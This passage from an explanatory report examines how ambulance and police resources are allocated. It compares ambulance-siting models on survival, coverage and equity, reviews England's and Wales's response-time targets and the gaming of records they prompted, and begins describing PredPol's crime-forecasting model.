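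Meeting the 40% target would not by itself fulfil the settlement's promise of equal response. In the two-precinct city, limiting the time spent answering calls to 60% requires 15 cars in A and four in B. Both precincts then meet the target, but the average wait for a car is 0.4 minutes in A and 6.2 minutes in B. The difference would probably be smaller in Chicago, where districts have many more officers than precinct B, but it could still be substantial on a thinly staffed night shift or where dispatchers hold calls for the local beat car. To find out, the department would have to compare the full wait from call to arrival in each district, including the time before dispatch, which its monthly averages leave out.

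## Siting ambulances: coverage, survival and equal access

New York's fire and police analysts could calculate how long people would wait, but not how much harm the wait would do. Ambulance planners can estimate that harm for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, because medical researchers have estimated how the chance of survival falls with each minute of delay. Even so, most models for siting ambulances have been based only on response times.

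### Median, center and covering models

Suppose a county can open *q* stations. Let $d_i$ be the number of calls from place *i*, and $T_i$ the travel time to it from the nearest open station. The median model minimizes the average time, the center model minimizes the longest time, and the covering model maximizes the number of calls within a time limit *L*:

$$\min \sum_i d_i T_i \qquad\qquad \min\, \max_i T_i \qquad\qquad \max \sum_{i:\ T_i \le L} d_i$$

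Church and ReVelle published the covering model in 1974. A computer solves it with yes-or-no variables. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the county opens a station at site *j*, let $y_i$ be 1 if place *i* counts as covered, and let $N_i$ be the set of sites within the limit of place *i*:

$$\max \sum_i d_i\, y_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad y_i \le \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j, \qquad \sum_j x_j \le q$$

A place counts as covered if at least one open station is within the time limit. A second station within the limit adds nothing to the score, and neither does a station one minute beyond it.

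The covering model became the standard tool for siting ambulances. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, cite a 2003 survey that found 18 ambulance models, all based on coverage. They think planners like coverage because it is easy to explain, matches the targets many services already report, and gives optimization problems that ordinary software can solve.

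The basic model assumes that every station always has an ambulance ready. Daskin relaxed this assumption in 1983. If each ambulance is busy a fraction *b* of the time and *k* of them are within reach, the chance that at least one is free is $1 - b^k$. When ambulances are busy 30% of the time, having one within reach gives a place 70% coverage, and a second raises this to 91%. The formula assumes that ambulances are busy independently of one another, so it underestimates the chance that they are all out at once on a bad night.

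### What an eight-minute limit ignores

Erkut and colleagues proposed replacing the time limit with a survival function. They compare four published curves, one of which, by De Maio and colleagues, uses data from Ontario and depends only on response time. With *t* as the minutes from the call to the ambulance's arrival, the chance that a patient leaves hospital alive is

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.679 + 0.262\,t}}$$

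| Response time | Chance of survival | Counts as covered under an 8-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 33.6% | Yes |
| 5 min | 12.0% | Yes |
| 8 min | 5.9% | Yes |
| 9 min | 4.6% | No |
| 15 min | 1.0% | No |
| 20 min | 0.3% | No |

An ambulance that takes 8 minutes instead of 5 still meets the 8-minute limit, although the delay leads to about six more deaths per 100 cardiac arrests. Taking 9 minutes instead of 8 misses the limit but leads to about one more death per 100. If a service slowed from 5 minutes to 8 for every patient, half as many people would survive cardiac arrest, and its coverage figure would stay the same.

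Erkut and colleagues give an example of two places 18 minutes apart, one with ten times as many calls as the other. Under a 9-minute limit, the covering model puts the only station midway between them, because it can reach both from there. On the Ontario curve, a station in the busier place would save nearly seven times as many patients. (They report a ratio of over 7,000, but for an artificial and much steeper curve.)

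The survival curves are uncertain because they come from records of ordinary emergencies, not from experiments, and the time between collapse and the phone call is often a guess. Casinos were a rare exception because security cameras recorded the moment of collapse. In a study that Erkut and colleagues cite, casino guards gave cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and used defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm. Among patients shocked within three minutes, 74% survived, compared with 49% of those shocked later.

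Ambulance services respond faster to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Simply comparing survival rates across response times therefore makes speed look less useful than it is. *Does Every Minute Really Count?* tries to correct for this bias using French data. The bias may partly explain why one US study found little evidence that faster responses would improve survival unless they took less than five minutes.

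### The Edmonton test

Erkut and colleagues tested the objectives on data from Edmonton, Alberta, with 180 demand points and 16 possible station sites. They estimated survival from response time using a curve based on patients in Tucson and King County, Washington, averaged over factors such as whether a bystander gave CPR. Response time ran from the call to arrival, including about three minutes before the ambulance set off. For each number of stations from 1 to 16, they found the best sites under each objective and estimated how many patients would survive.

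The covering model's plans produced up to 7.7% fewer survivors than the survival model's, and the median model's up to 23.5% fewer. Under the covering model's plans, fewer patients survived with nine stations than with eight, probably because ambulances were moved to reach places just inside the limit, where few patients survive. Thirteen stations covered the whole city, so a fourteenth could not improve coverage, although adding one under the survival model would still save more people.

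These simple models left out busy ambulances and variation in journey times. The next table shows the expected number of survivors with six ambulances, each busy 30% of the time on average, when the planner's model leaves out both factors and when it includes them.

| Objective | Complications ignored | Complications included |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average response time | 697 | 745 |
| Highest coverage | 762 | 809 |
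| Most survivors | 809 | 809 |

A better covering model thus did about as well as the survival model in this case. Across 126 combinations of fleet size and workload, the most realistic versions of both models gave the same number of survivors in 40% of cases, the survival version did better in 34%, and the covering version did better in 25%. When journey times vary, the probability of arriving within the limit falls gradually with distance, much as survival does. The paper's strongest evidence is therefore against crude coverage models and average response times, not against coverage in general. *Coverage, survivability or response time* (2016) gives more support to the survival objective, since plans designed to maximize survival did better in its simulations on both survival and coverage.

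The researchers applied the cardiac arrest curve to every urgent call in Edmonton, about 29% of the total, and assumed that nobody else would die, so their figures do not forecast real survivors. They had more detailed records for nearby Calgary, where dispatchers gave top priority to 14,152 calls in 2004 and classed at most 598 of these, about 4%, as cardiac arrests. The others included breathing problems, falls, fires and traffic accidents, for which a delay may matter less or matter at a different stage. Planners who apply one curve to all these calls are siting ambulances by the needs of a small minority.

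Erkut and colleagues defend their use of cardiac arrest survival by noting that the common standard, reaching 90% of urgent calls within about 8 or 9 minutes, also derives from research on cardiac arrest. This is a fair reply to supporters of the standard, but both measures leave out other patients. Erkut and colleagues also report that the best sites stayed the same under a "high" and a "low" survival curve. This is weak evidence that the choice of curve doesn't matter, because the low curve was the high one divided by two, and halving every patient's chance of survival cannot change which plan saves the most. A better test would vary how quickly survival falls as response times lengthen. The researchers suggest combining separate curves for different emergencies, weighted by how common each is, once there is enough medical evidence to do so.

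### Why saving the most lives favours dense areas

An ambulance in a town has more patients within a few minutes' drive than one in the countryside. This advantage is greater because the chance of survival falls fastest in the first few minutes, so a very short wait and a very long one are better than two moderate waits. Suppose two villages 20 minutes apart each have 100 cardiac arrests, and one ambulance, always free, serves both. The average response time is 10 minutes wherever the ambulance waits along the road. But on the Ontario curve, about 34 of the 200 patients survive if it waits in one of the villages, and seven if it waits midway.

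In the median model, cutting a response time from 20 minutes to 10 counts ten times as much as cutting one from 2 minutes to 1, although the first cut raises survival by 3.3 percentage points and the second by 5.0. A planner who switches from minimizing response times to maximizing survival may therefore make service less equal.

*Spatial allocation of emergency medical services* (Felder and Brinkmann, 2002) compares minimizing the death rate with providing equal access. As Erkut and colleagues summarize the paper's argument, equal access is hard to criticize as a policy, but it implies that lives have different values in different places, because saving a life can cost much more in a sparsely populated area.

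The square-root law from New York's fire project shows how this happens. Let region *i* have $\lambda_i$ emergencies a year and $n_i$ available ambulances, and suppose its response time $T_i$ is proportional to the square root of its area per ambulance. One more ambulance then shortens the response by about $T_i/2n_i$ and saves about

$$\lambda_i\, |s'(T_i)|\, \frac{T_i}{2 n_i}$$

lives a year, where $|s'(T_i)|$ is the survival chance lost per extra minute. Under equal access, *T* is the same everywhere and each region has the same number of ambulances per square mile. The lives saved by one more ambulance are then proportional to $\lambda_i/n_i$, the number of emergencies per ambulance. If the city has ten times as many emergencies per square mile as the countryside, an extra ambulance saves ten times as many lives there. If ambulances cost the same in both places, a planner who insists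 on equal access is paying ten times as much to save a rural life as to save an urban one.

Minimizing deaths equalizes the cost of saving one more life in urban and rural regions, so rural patients wait longer. If the chance of survival fell linearly with time, they would wait about 2.2 times as long as urban patients. Public authorities have mostly moved toward allowing longer rural waits. Besides the longer US limit for rural calls, Erkut and colleagues report a common limit of 30 minutes for wilderness areas.

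### The case for each side

The argument for maximizing survivors is that every death should count equally, so a region should choose the plan with the fewest deaths. If it keeps ambulances in the countryside for the sake of equal access, some city residents die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can identify them in advance, but each loses as much as a rural patient who dies.

Rural residents also gain something from good service in towns, because they may have emergencies there while working, shopping or travelling. For cardiac arrest in a remote village, the casino results suggest that a trained neighbour with a defibrillator could do more than an ambulance 15 minutes away, probably at a much lower cost. On this view, equal ambulance times are a poor measure of how well a county serves its rural residents.

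Supporters of equal access can use the same arithmetic. Once a planner has placed ambulances to minimize deaths, one more would save as many lives in the countryside as in the city. If the two regions have equal areas and the countryside has a tenth of the emergencies, an extra ambulance there would raise each patient's chance of survival ten times as much as one in the city would. Rural patients go without it because there are few of them, even though each would gain more, and the same objection supports maximin.

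They can also reject the claim that equal access values rural lives more than urban ones. A county keeps a small village school open on the principle that every child has a right to a school, not because village children's education matters more than city children's. Similarly, if the state owes each resident a reasonable chance of rescue, cost per life saved is the wrong way to judge whether it has met that duty. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because diverting money to a small school rarely causes deaths, whereas diverting it from city ambulances can.

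A survival model that uses the cardiac arrest curve for everyone also probably underestimates what rural patients gain from a faster response. Cutting a remote farm's wait from 30 minutes to 20 adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest, so the model gives it almost no weight. The same ten minutes could matter far more to someone bleeding in a crashed car. Even a planner who cares only about saving the most lives should therefore be concerned about using such a model.

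Strict equality is hard to defend if many more people die as a result. A maximum wait, like the 12-minute rule in the two-town example, is much more reasonable, especially if the county publishes how many fewer people survive because of it. Residents could then take that number into account when they debate the rule.

### Measuring envy in Hanover County

Researchers have also tried to build compromises into the objective. Chanta used data from Hanover County, Virginia, to test a model that minimizes envy, defined as the gap in service between a zone and a better-served one. The model adds up the envy between all zones, weighted by each zone's share of demand. Chanta measured service by distance to the ambulances in the first version and by the patient's chance of survival in the second.

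The fairness model saved more lives when it was based on survival than when it was based on distance. The survival version also saved more than other common models, including coverage, the center model, and one that minimized the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Fairness may still reduce the number of survivors, because by definition no plan can save more people than the one that maximizes expected survivors under the same assumptions. But the result suggests that common objectives can reflect the goal of saving lives so poorly that a fairness model based on survival saves more people than they do.

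Chanta also compared the three ways of adding a rural goal to coverage. For each, she set a minimum result for one goal, optimized the other, and repeated this with different minimums. This produces the Pareto frontier, the set of allocations in which neither goal can improve without worsening the other. Shortening the longest distance from an uncovered zone to a station gave those zones the shortest average distances. Minimizing the number of uncovered rural zones gave officials more plans to choose from.

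*Fairness and Efficiency*, a paper on metropolitan ambulance services, uses the same method to address gaps between city centres and suburbs. In *Identifying trade-offs in equity and efficiency*, Enayati, Mayorga and colleagues (2019) decided together where to base ambulances and which one to send to each call. This gave better results than always sending the nearest ambulance, especially on their measures of equity.

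### Nash welfare in Utrecht

Jagtenberg (2016), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, proposed a compromise based on the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose each person in place *i* has a chance $u_i$ of timely help, and $d_i$ is the place's share of demand. Instead of adding the chances together, the Nash model multiplies them:

$$\max \prod_i u_i^{\,d_i} \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \max \sum_i d_i \log u_i$$

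The logarithm makes equal proportional gains count equally. Raising a village's chance from 10% to 20% counts as much per resident as raising a city's from 40% to 80%. If any place has no chance, the product is zero. In the two-town example from the start of the report, if a town's score falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the 20 minutes, the Nash model puts the ambulance 2 minutes outside the larger town.

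A second example from the thesis shows how total coverage and equal access can conflict. Two zones 30 minutes apart, one with 90% of demand and the other with 10%, share two ambulances, each busy 30% of the time. Maximizing coverage puts both ambulances in the high-demand zone and reaches 82% of all calls in time, but fewer than 1% of calls from the low-demand zone. The Nash model puts one ambulance in each zone and reaches 70% of calls in each zone in time.

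Jagtenberg then applied the model to the Dutch province of Utrecht, with 16 ambulances, 217 postcodes and a travel-time limit of 12 minutes. The table compares the Nash plan with the plan that has the best total, assuming that ambulances are busy 75% of the time.

| What counts as service | Best total | Nash plan | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help within 12 minutes, fixed journey times | 61.4% | 51.8% | 16% |
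| Help within 12 minutes, variable journey times | 61.6% | 60.1% | 2% |
| Survival of cardiac arrest | 13.1% | 12.2% | 6% |

The same principle of fairness appears to require a large sacrifice or almost none, depending on how the analyst measures service. If journey times are fixed, a postcode 13 minutes from the nearest ambulance misses the time limit and scores zero. The Nash model multiplies the postcodes' scores, so a single zero makes the whole product zero, and the model must put an ambulance within reach of every postcode, however few people live there. If journey times vary, a trip that averages 13 minutes sometimes takes 11, so the postcode scores above zero and the model can place ambulances more freely. An official who rejected fairness because of the 16% figure would be reacting mainly to the sharp time limit.

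Jagtenberg also found that the two plans were very similar when at least 80% of residents could get help in time. Dutch services typically reach 95% of their most urgent calls within 15 minutes, so they may face little conflict between the two. The plans differ more when ambulances are scarce, and a 75% workload is high compared with the usual range of 30–70% given by Erkut and colleagues.

Several ambulance plans can have almost the same total coverage but favour different villages. In *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, Jagtenberg and Mason (2020) ask whether choosing one such plan permanently is arbitrary, and propose alternating between plans. In the thesis version of this work, the best single plan reached 91.0% of simulated calls in time. A Nash mixture of four plans reached 90.7% but scored higher on the fairness measure (0.853 versus 0.834).

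This is a small sacrifice, but the comparison left out the postcodes that no existing base could reach within 12 minutes, because including any of them would have made the product zero. The residents with the worst service had no influence on a calculation meant to be fair. Using survival chances, as Jagtenberg suggests, would let the model include them, because even a late ambulance has some value. Alternating between plans equalizes service only over time, as in the two-town example.

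### Helicopters in Iceland

In Iceland, most people live in the southwest, and much of the north and east is far from advanced care. Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues considered 21 airports and airstrips as bases in *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland* (2023), using the locations of 45,394 top-priority incidents. They defined response time as the time from the emergency call to the helicopter's arrival, including 15 minutes for preparation.

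They compared the covering model with a "fringe-sensitive" version that is also designed to shorten response times for people beyond the limit. They tested one, two and three bases, limits of 45, 60 and 75 minutes, and plans with and without the existing base in Reykjavík, using both population and incident data. The two models produced different sites in seven of the 18 combinations compared. The clearest difference came with two bases and a 45-minute limit. The covering model put the second base at Sauðárkrókur in the north, which left most of the east uncovered, while the fringe-sensitive model put it further east at Grímsstaðir.

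With two bases and a 60-minute limit, the models gave the same results. If planners could start from scratch, bases at Húsafell and Grímsstaðir would cover 97% of incidents. But Grímsstaðir is a farm settlement with a harsh climate and few services, and the Reykjavík base is very unlikely to move. Keeping Reykjavík and adding Akureyri, a northern town with a hospital, would cover 94.2%. Adding Egilsstaðir instead would cover 88.5%, but would probably do more for people in the east, who have little advanced emergency care. The researchers considered both options efficient and fair and did not choose between them.

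The difference of nearly six percentage points is weaker evidence for Akureyri than it looks, because coverage is an odd measure for a helicopter. About 59% of the incidents were within 10 km of the national hospital in Reykjavík, where a road ambulance would usually be quicker. Counting them as covered raises the coverage of every plan that includes Reykjavík without helping those patients. The researchers reran the models without these incidents and got the same sites for one or two bases, but lower coverage. To choose between Akureyri and Egilsstaðir, it would be more useful to know how many patients each base would reach much sooner than any other care could.

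### Rural Ohio and the journey to hospital

Recent work has also measured delays after the ambulance arrives. Kidando, Owusu-Danquah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Post-Crash Care Availability of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) to Elderly Groups*, linked crash and ambulance records from Ohio to study delays for older people. Rural patients took longer to reach hospital care, and crews spent the most time at the scene with older patients. Distance to care, bad weather and crashes with several patients also contributed to delays.

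The researchers then ran covering models for a rural part of the state, and these models included the journey to hospital as well as the ambulance's response. Planning ambulance stations and hospitals together increased the share of older residents who could get care within the time limits. An ambulance service can rarely decide where to build a hospital, so it may not be able to achieve these gains by itself. But it can include the journey to hospital when it compares places, because two villages with the same response time do not have equal access to emergency care if one is ten minutes from a hospital and the other is an hour away.

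## Ambulance response targets in England and Wales

A government can give ambulance services the same objective as a covering model just by setting a response-time target. From the late 1990s until 2017, services in England had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes. Managers' jobs came to depend on this target, and they changed the service, and in some places the records, to meet it.

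### Where the eight minutes came from

The National Health Service (NHS) took over ambulances from local councils in 1974 and found that standards varied by area for no good reason. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) explain in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the government then set common standards based on a study by operational research consultants. Ambulances in metropolitan areas had to reach half of all emergency calls within 7 minutes and 95% within 14. Elsewhere the limits were 8 and 20 minutes. After a review in 1996, English services began sorting calls into three categories. The government told them to reach 75% of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes by March 2001.

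The health regulator later wrote that meeting the target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 having heart attacks. A Scottish study gave some basis for expecting a benefit. In it, 6% of cardiac arrest patients seen within 14 minutes lived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that 8% would have done so if help had come within 8 minutes, and 10% within 5. But the 8-minute limit dates from 1974, before this study. The researchers stressed the value of giving defibrillators to firefighters, police and volunteers, who could often arrive sooner than an ambulance.

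At first, the response-time clock started when the call handler had taken down the details. It stopped when the first approved responder arrived, even if that was a paramedic on a motorbike who could not take anyone to hospital. A 2005 government report moved the start to when the call reached the control room.

### One target in four nations

All four UK nations adopted the target, but only England publicly punished services for missing it. From 2002 to 2005, English ambulance services were rated each year from zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars, which meant bad headlines and could get its chief executive fired. Bevan and Hamblin treated the difference between the nations as a natural experiment.

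| Nation | Deadline for reaching 75% | Response to failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 2001 | Star ratings | Average of 75% from 2003 |
| Wales | 2001 | Target cut to 65%, then 60% | Missed all three targets |
| Scotland | 2007–08 | No public ranking | Below 60% |
| Northern Ireland | 2005 | No public ranking | 51% in 2005–06 |

In 2000–01, three of England's 32 ambulance services met the target. Four years later, 26 of 31 did. Services made almost no progress in reaching less urgent calls within 8 minutes, a measure that did not count towards their star ratings.

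Wales is the best comparison because it had the same deadline and sorted calls in nearly the same way. It also spent more per person than rural English services. The low figures for Scotland and Northern Ireland are weaker evidence because their deadlines were later. The study cannot separate the effect of public shame from that of the threat to managers' jobs. Hamblin also worked for the Healthcare Commission, the regulator that published the last ratings.

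### Times just under eight minutes

Some of England's reported improvement came from altered records. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, the Healthcare Commission's predecessor, plotted how many calls each service had reached at each response time. In accurate records, the number of calls tails off gradually as response times get longer. In some services it jumped at 8 minutes and dropped immediately afterwards, because staff had "corrected" times that were slightly too long.

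The inspectors tested for this by fitting a trend to the calls with recorded times between 7:01 and 8:00, using it to predict how many would fall between 8:01 and 9:00, and comparing the prediction with the recorded number. About a third of services had altered times by hand. The practice continued after the inspection. Control room staff at the Wiltshire service, one of the worst offenders, changed nearly 600 category A times between April 2005 and July 2006.

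The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections to response times had raised a service's performance by at most 6%, while some services had improved by up to 20%, so altered times probably didn't account for most of the gain in those services. But the estimate doesn't include the effect of choosing which calls to count. The share of emergency calls in category A varied fivefold between services, and a service could raise its score by leaving out calls it expected to reach late. Staff at many services alleged that this happened, though inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. Staff also complained that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient was "seen as a failure".

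### Sending first and asking later

The target also encouraged dispatching that was wasteful but within the rules. In 2011 the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* criticized services for sending more vehicles than a patient needed and then standing down the extra ones. If each vehicle has a 60% chance of arriving within 8 minutes and their delays are independent, sending two raises the chance that at least one arrives in time to 84%. But sending the second vehicle may leave none free for the next caller.

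*Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 8-minute target had come to cover nearly half of all 999 calls. The most urgent group, "Red 1", made up only about 3% of calls, and "Red 2" another 40–45%. For Red 2 calls, the clock started no later than 60 seconds after someone answered. By that point call handlers had identified the problem in only 5% of cases, so dispatchers sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong.

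Ambulance services also sent cars to "stop the clock". A lone paramedic who arrived by car within 8 minutes met the target, even if the patient then waited much longer for an ambulance that could take them to hospital. The remaining calls, classed as "green", had no national time limit, and some of these callers, often elderly and frail, waited for hours.

The medical case for reaching so many people within 8 minutes was weak. One UK study followed 12,319 patients with supposedly life-threatening emergencies and found no difference in deaths when the response took longer than 8 minutes, after adjusting for differences between patients and services. Some bias may remain if crews reached the sickest people fastest, but the finding gives little support for treating half of all callers like cardiac arrest patients.

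### Testing a slower decision

NHS England's Ambulance Response Programme tried to end these practices in two stages. First, call handlers asked three short questions to pick out patients who were not breathing or were unconscious with noisy breathing, and dispatchers sent help to them immediately. Second, for other calls, handlers had up to three minutes, later four, instead of one to identify the problem before the clock started.

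Turner and colleagues compared services that made this change in 2015 with four that had not yet made it. Of 30 measures, 23 improved, five did not change significantly and two got worse, both for green calls. The researchers estimated that the change would free a vehicle for another call about 10,000 times a week across England.

The share of Red 2 calls reached within 8 minutes also rose by 6.6%, but this is weak evidence that patients got help sooner, because the clock now started about a minute later on average. According to NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a paper for a private board meeting, the average time from call to arrival did not change for red calls. The paper also reported that the longest Red 2 waits, which affected about one patient in 20, fell by up to three minutes, more than the average shift in the clock.

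In the second stage, three services tried new call categories in 2016. Nobody could compare these services directly with others, because the new categories contained different patients. Turner and colleagues concluded that they could not say that the new system was better or worse, "only that it is different". Ambulance crews told the researchers that they often had to begin by apologizing to patients for the wait.

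Jonathan Benger, one of the programme's leaders, was more confident, stating in *What's next for England's ambulance services* that none of the 14 million patients studied had come to harm. The safety evidence came mainly from incident reports and reviews of long waits, which can miss deaths that staff never connect with a dispatching rule. It therefore supports only the claim that services found no sign of harm.

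### Rural patients and regional averages

A service can meet a regional target while serving its rural patients badly. Suppose 80 of every 100 calls are urban and 20 are rural. If crews reach 90% of the urban calls within 8 minutes but only 15% of the rural ones, the service scores exactly 75%. A manager who wants a higher score will usually put the next ambulance in a town. England's second rule for category A, that 95% of responses should arrive within 19 minutes in rural services and 14 in urban ones, reduced this problem. But the 5 calls in 100 allowed to exceed the limit could all be rural, which would be a quarter of all rural calls.

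Inspectors heard allegations that some services had concentrated ambulances in densely populated areas. Five of the services that Bevan and Hamblin tracked reached fewer than half of their category A calls on time in 2000–01. Four of the five were rural, but the worst was London. Within Wales, the share reached on time in 2005–06 ranged from 40% to 70%, and some but not all of the worst areas were sparsely populated.

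The table compares mainly rural with mainly urban areas in the three services in the Ambulance Response Programme's trial, before and after they adopted the final version of the new categories. Response times run from when the call connects to when the first ambulance service vehicle arrives, and the figures cover every call that crews attended.

| Service | Rural median wait compared with urban (before / after) | Rural 95th-percentile wait compared with urban (before / after) |
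|---|---|---|
| South Western | 5:13 longer / 5:50 longer | 19:13 shorter / 13:54 shorter |
| West Midlands | 0:41 longer / 1:05 longer | 5:22 shorter / 5:49 shorter |
| Yorkshire | 0:50 longer / 0:29 longer | 10:09 longer / 4:45 shorter |

A typical rural patient waited longer in all three services, but the very long waits were mostly in towns. Turner and colleagues suspect that heavy demand and traffic caused them. The figures mix all levels of urgency, so they do not show how quickly crews reached rural cardiac arrests, and many of the long urban waits may have been for minor problems.

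NHS England's board had received a more favourable account four months earlier. Its paper reported that in the West Midlands the slowest rural responses had gone from 5.5 minutes longer than urban ones to 7.5 minutes shorter. In the final evaluation, they were already shorter than urban ones before the new categories were introduced.

### A mean and a 90th percentile

The board paper proposed a time standard for every category of patient who needs a vehicle.

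| Category | Examples | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: life-threatening | Cardiac arrest, blocked airway | 7½ min | 15 min |
| 2: emergency | Stroke, probable heart attack, sepsis | 18 min | 36 min |
| 3: urgent | Minor burns, abdominal pain | None | 90 min |
| 4: non-urgent | Problems that need assessment but are not urgent | None | 180 min |

The 90th percentile is the time within which crews reach nine patients out of ten. It replaced a standard that a service could meet however long one patient in four waited. But it meant publishing longer times, which Benger, the paper's author, thought the public might find "unpalatable" for the sickest patients. A mean gave a shorter headline figure and, unlike the percentage of patients reached within a time limit, it included the length of every patient's wait. The mean for category 1 later became 7 minutes.

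The mean depends on how long the slowest tenth of patients wait, which does not affect the 90th percentile. But many short waits can keep the mean low even when a group of patients waits a long time, and the 90th percentile shows some of these long waits. Even so, a service can meet both category 2 standards while leaving some patients waiting far too long. If nine patients wait 10 minutes each and the tenth waits 90, the mean is 18 minutes and nine out of ten are well within 36. If the slowest tenth are mostly rural, their long waits can go unnoticed under the new system, much as they did under the old one.

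The proposed limits were based partly on what services could achieve. For one group of category 2 calls, the trial services reached 90% of patients within about 19, 35 and 42 minutes. The paper was explicit about the value choice, accepting "that some patients may wait longer than under the previous system" so that most would do better, but its readers were board members in a private session. In July 2017 the health secretary authorized the changes for all of England. Bruce Keogh, NHS England's medical director, promised an end to "hitting the target but missing the point", as Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports.

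### England in 2026

A stroke patient's call, which might once have had an 8-minute target, now falls into category 2. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) gives the mean category 2 response time in July 2026 as 29 minutes 49 seconds and the 90th percentile as just over an hour. Under the 2017 rules, the clock for these calls can start up to four minutes after the call connects. If the patient needs to go to hospital, the clock stops only when the vehicle that will take them arrives.

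The official standard is still a mean of 18 minutes (NHS Alliance, *NHS Activity Tracker*, 2026), but NHS England temporarily relaxed it to 30 minutes as part of a plan to repair urgent care, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS organizations. July's result missed the standard by nearly 12 minutes but was 11 seconds inside the temporary target. In October 2026 the Bedford Independent reported that the East of England service had cut its category 2 times by six minutes and met national targets for the first time since the pandemic (Hutchinson, *East of England Ambulance Service cuts response times by six minutes*, 2026). Residents need to know which target the service met to judge this improvement.

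The mean response time for category 1 calls, which are for the sickest patients, was 8 minutes. England last met the 7-minute standard in April 2021. But services have met the 15-minute standard for the 90th percentile every month since December 2024, so very long waits for these patients are fairly rare.

Ambulance services control only part of these times. In July 2026 crews spent an average of 28 minutes handing each patient over to a hospital, and they could not answer another call during that time. The response is also only part of the patient's delay. In March 2026 stroke patients reached hospital an average of 88 minutes after the call, then waited another 70 minutes for a brain scan.

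### Wales turns to survival

Wales kept the 8-minute limit longer than England did, and aimed to reach 65% of its most urgent "red" calls within that time. A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, concluded that the targets were no longer fit for purpose, and a later review found no evidence that the existing model led to better outcomes (Welsh Government (2025)). On 1 July 2025 the Welsh Government began a one-year pilot that put cardiac and respiratory arrests in a new "purple" category. It now judges the response to these calls mainly by patient outcomes, including survival.

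The red category remains for other life-threatening emergencies. Some calls that used to be red now go through rapid screening, where a clinician listens live or reviews the call straight away to decide whether the patient needs a vehicle immediately (Swinburn, 2026). Health Business' *Purple 999 category for cardiac arrests in Wales* reports that crews still aim to reach purple and red calls within six to eight minutes. The reform therefore changes how the government judges the service more than how quickly crews are expected to arrive.

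A survival measure gives the service a reason to improve everything that keeps a patient alive, including CPR by bystanders and public defibrillators. Neither counted toward the old target. But survival is hard to measure over a short period. Suppose a service treats 2,000 cardiac arrests a year and 6% of patients, or 120 people, survive. Chance could move that total by about 20 either way. A real improvement to 7% would add only 20 survivors, too few to distinguish from chance in one year's figures.

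This matters for the pilot because its future depends on a successful evaluation, according to the Welsh Government's *Changes to ambulance response to focus on saving more lives*. Health Business' *Welsh ambulance response times improve* links the new categories to faster hospital handovers, but the improvements it cites came between May and June 2025, before the categories existed, so they are not evidence that the pilot worked.

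### The case for a simple target

Bevan and Hamblin defend public targets despite the gaming they describe, arguing that managers act on them. On this view, if nobody is tempted to game a measure, people probably do not take it seriously. Bevan and Hamblin cite an experiment in which Judith Hibbard and colleagues publicly ranked 24 Wisconsin hospitals. These hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than hospitals that received their results privately or not at all. They did not lose patients, so their motive was probably reputation. In Scotland, officials published hospital outcomes without ranking them, and staff rarely used the figures.

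This evidence supports public ranking more than it supports response-time targets. New York published death rates for heart surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and hospitals named as poor performers took action. Outcome measures can be gamed too, since New York's reports gave surgeons a reason to turn away difficult cases. But response times are more practical to use, because a service knows them the same day and a family can check them with a watch. Survival figures depend on hospital records and need statistical adjustment before anyone can compare services fairly.

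The English results show that a time target can change behaviour, though Bevan and Hamblin had no data on whether more patients survived. They wanted services to report response times, how many ambulances carried defibrillators, and how often crews restarted a patient's heart. If response times improved but crews restarted no more hearts, inspectors would have a reason to examine how the service had achieved its times.

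## Predictive policing: forecasting crime from police records

In England, some ambulance staff altered recorded response times to meet a target. Police records can mislead even if nobody alters them, because officers discover some crimes only in the places they patrol. The problem is greater when a police force uses those records to decide where to patrol next.

The queueing models for patrol cars estimate how many cars a precinct needs to answer its calls, but not where officers should go between calls. In the 1990s, US departments began searching their digital records for "hot spots", small areas with a lot of crime, and sending extra officers there. According to The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, then developed PredPol, a program released in 2011 that ranks small squares of a city by how much crime it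 forecasts in each. Departments gave officers a new map for each shift and asked them to spend their time between calls in the marked squares, which turned the forecast into a rule for allocating patrol time.

### Crimes as earthquakes

PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary temporarily raises the risk of another nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a police area into squares 150 metres wide. The expected rate of crime in square *n* at time *t* is

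$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate, which the program estimates from the past 365 days of records. Each earlier crime in the square, at time $t_n^i$, raises the rate by $\theta\omega$, and this increase then fades. A crime triggers an average of $\theta$ further crimes, with an average delay of $1/\omega$.

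Suppose a square has a background rate of one burglary every 100 days, $\theta$ is 0.1 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day. A burglary doubles the square's daily risk from 1% to 2%, and half of the increase is gone after a week. During that week, the square ranks above another square with a steady risk of 1.5%.

In practice, the background rate mattered most. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the squares on the program's map appeared again the next day and 62% appeared thirty days later, compared with 27% and 3% for the maps drawn by the division's crime analyst. The program therefore concentrated patrols on the same places much more than the analyst did.

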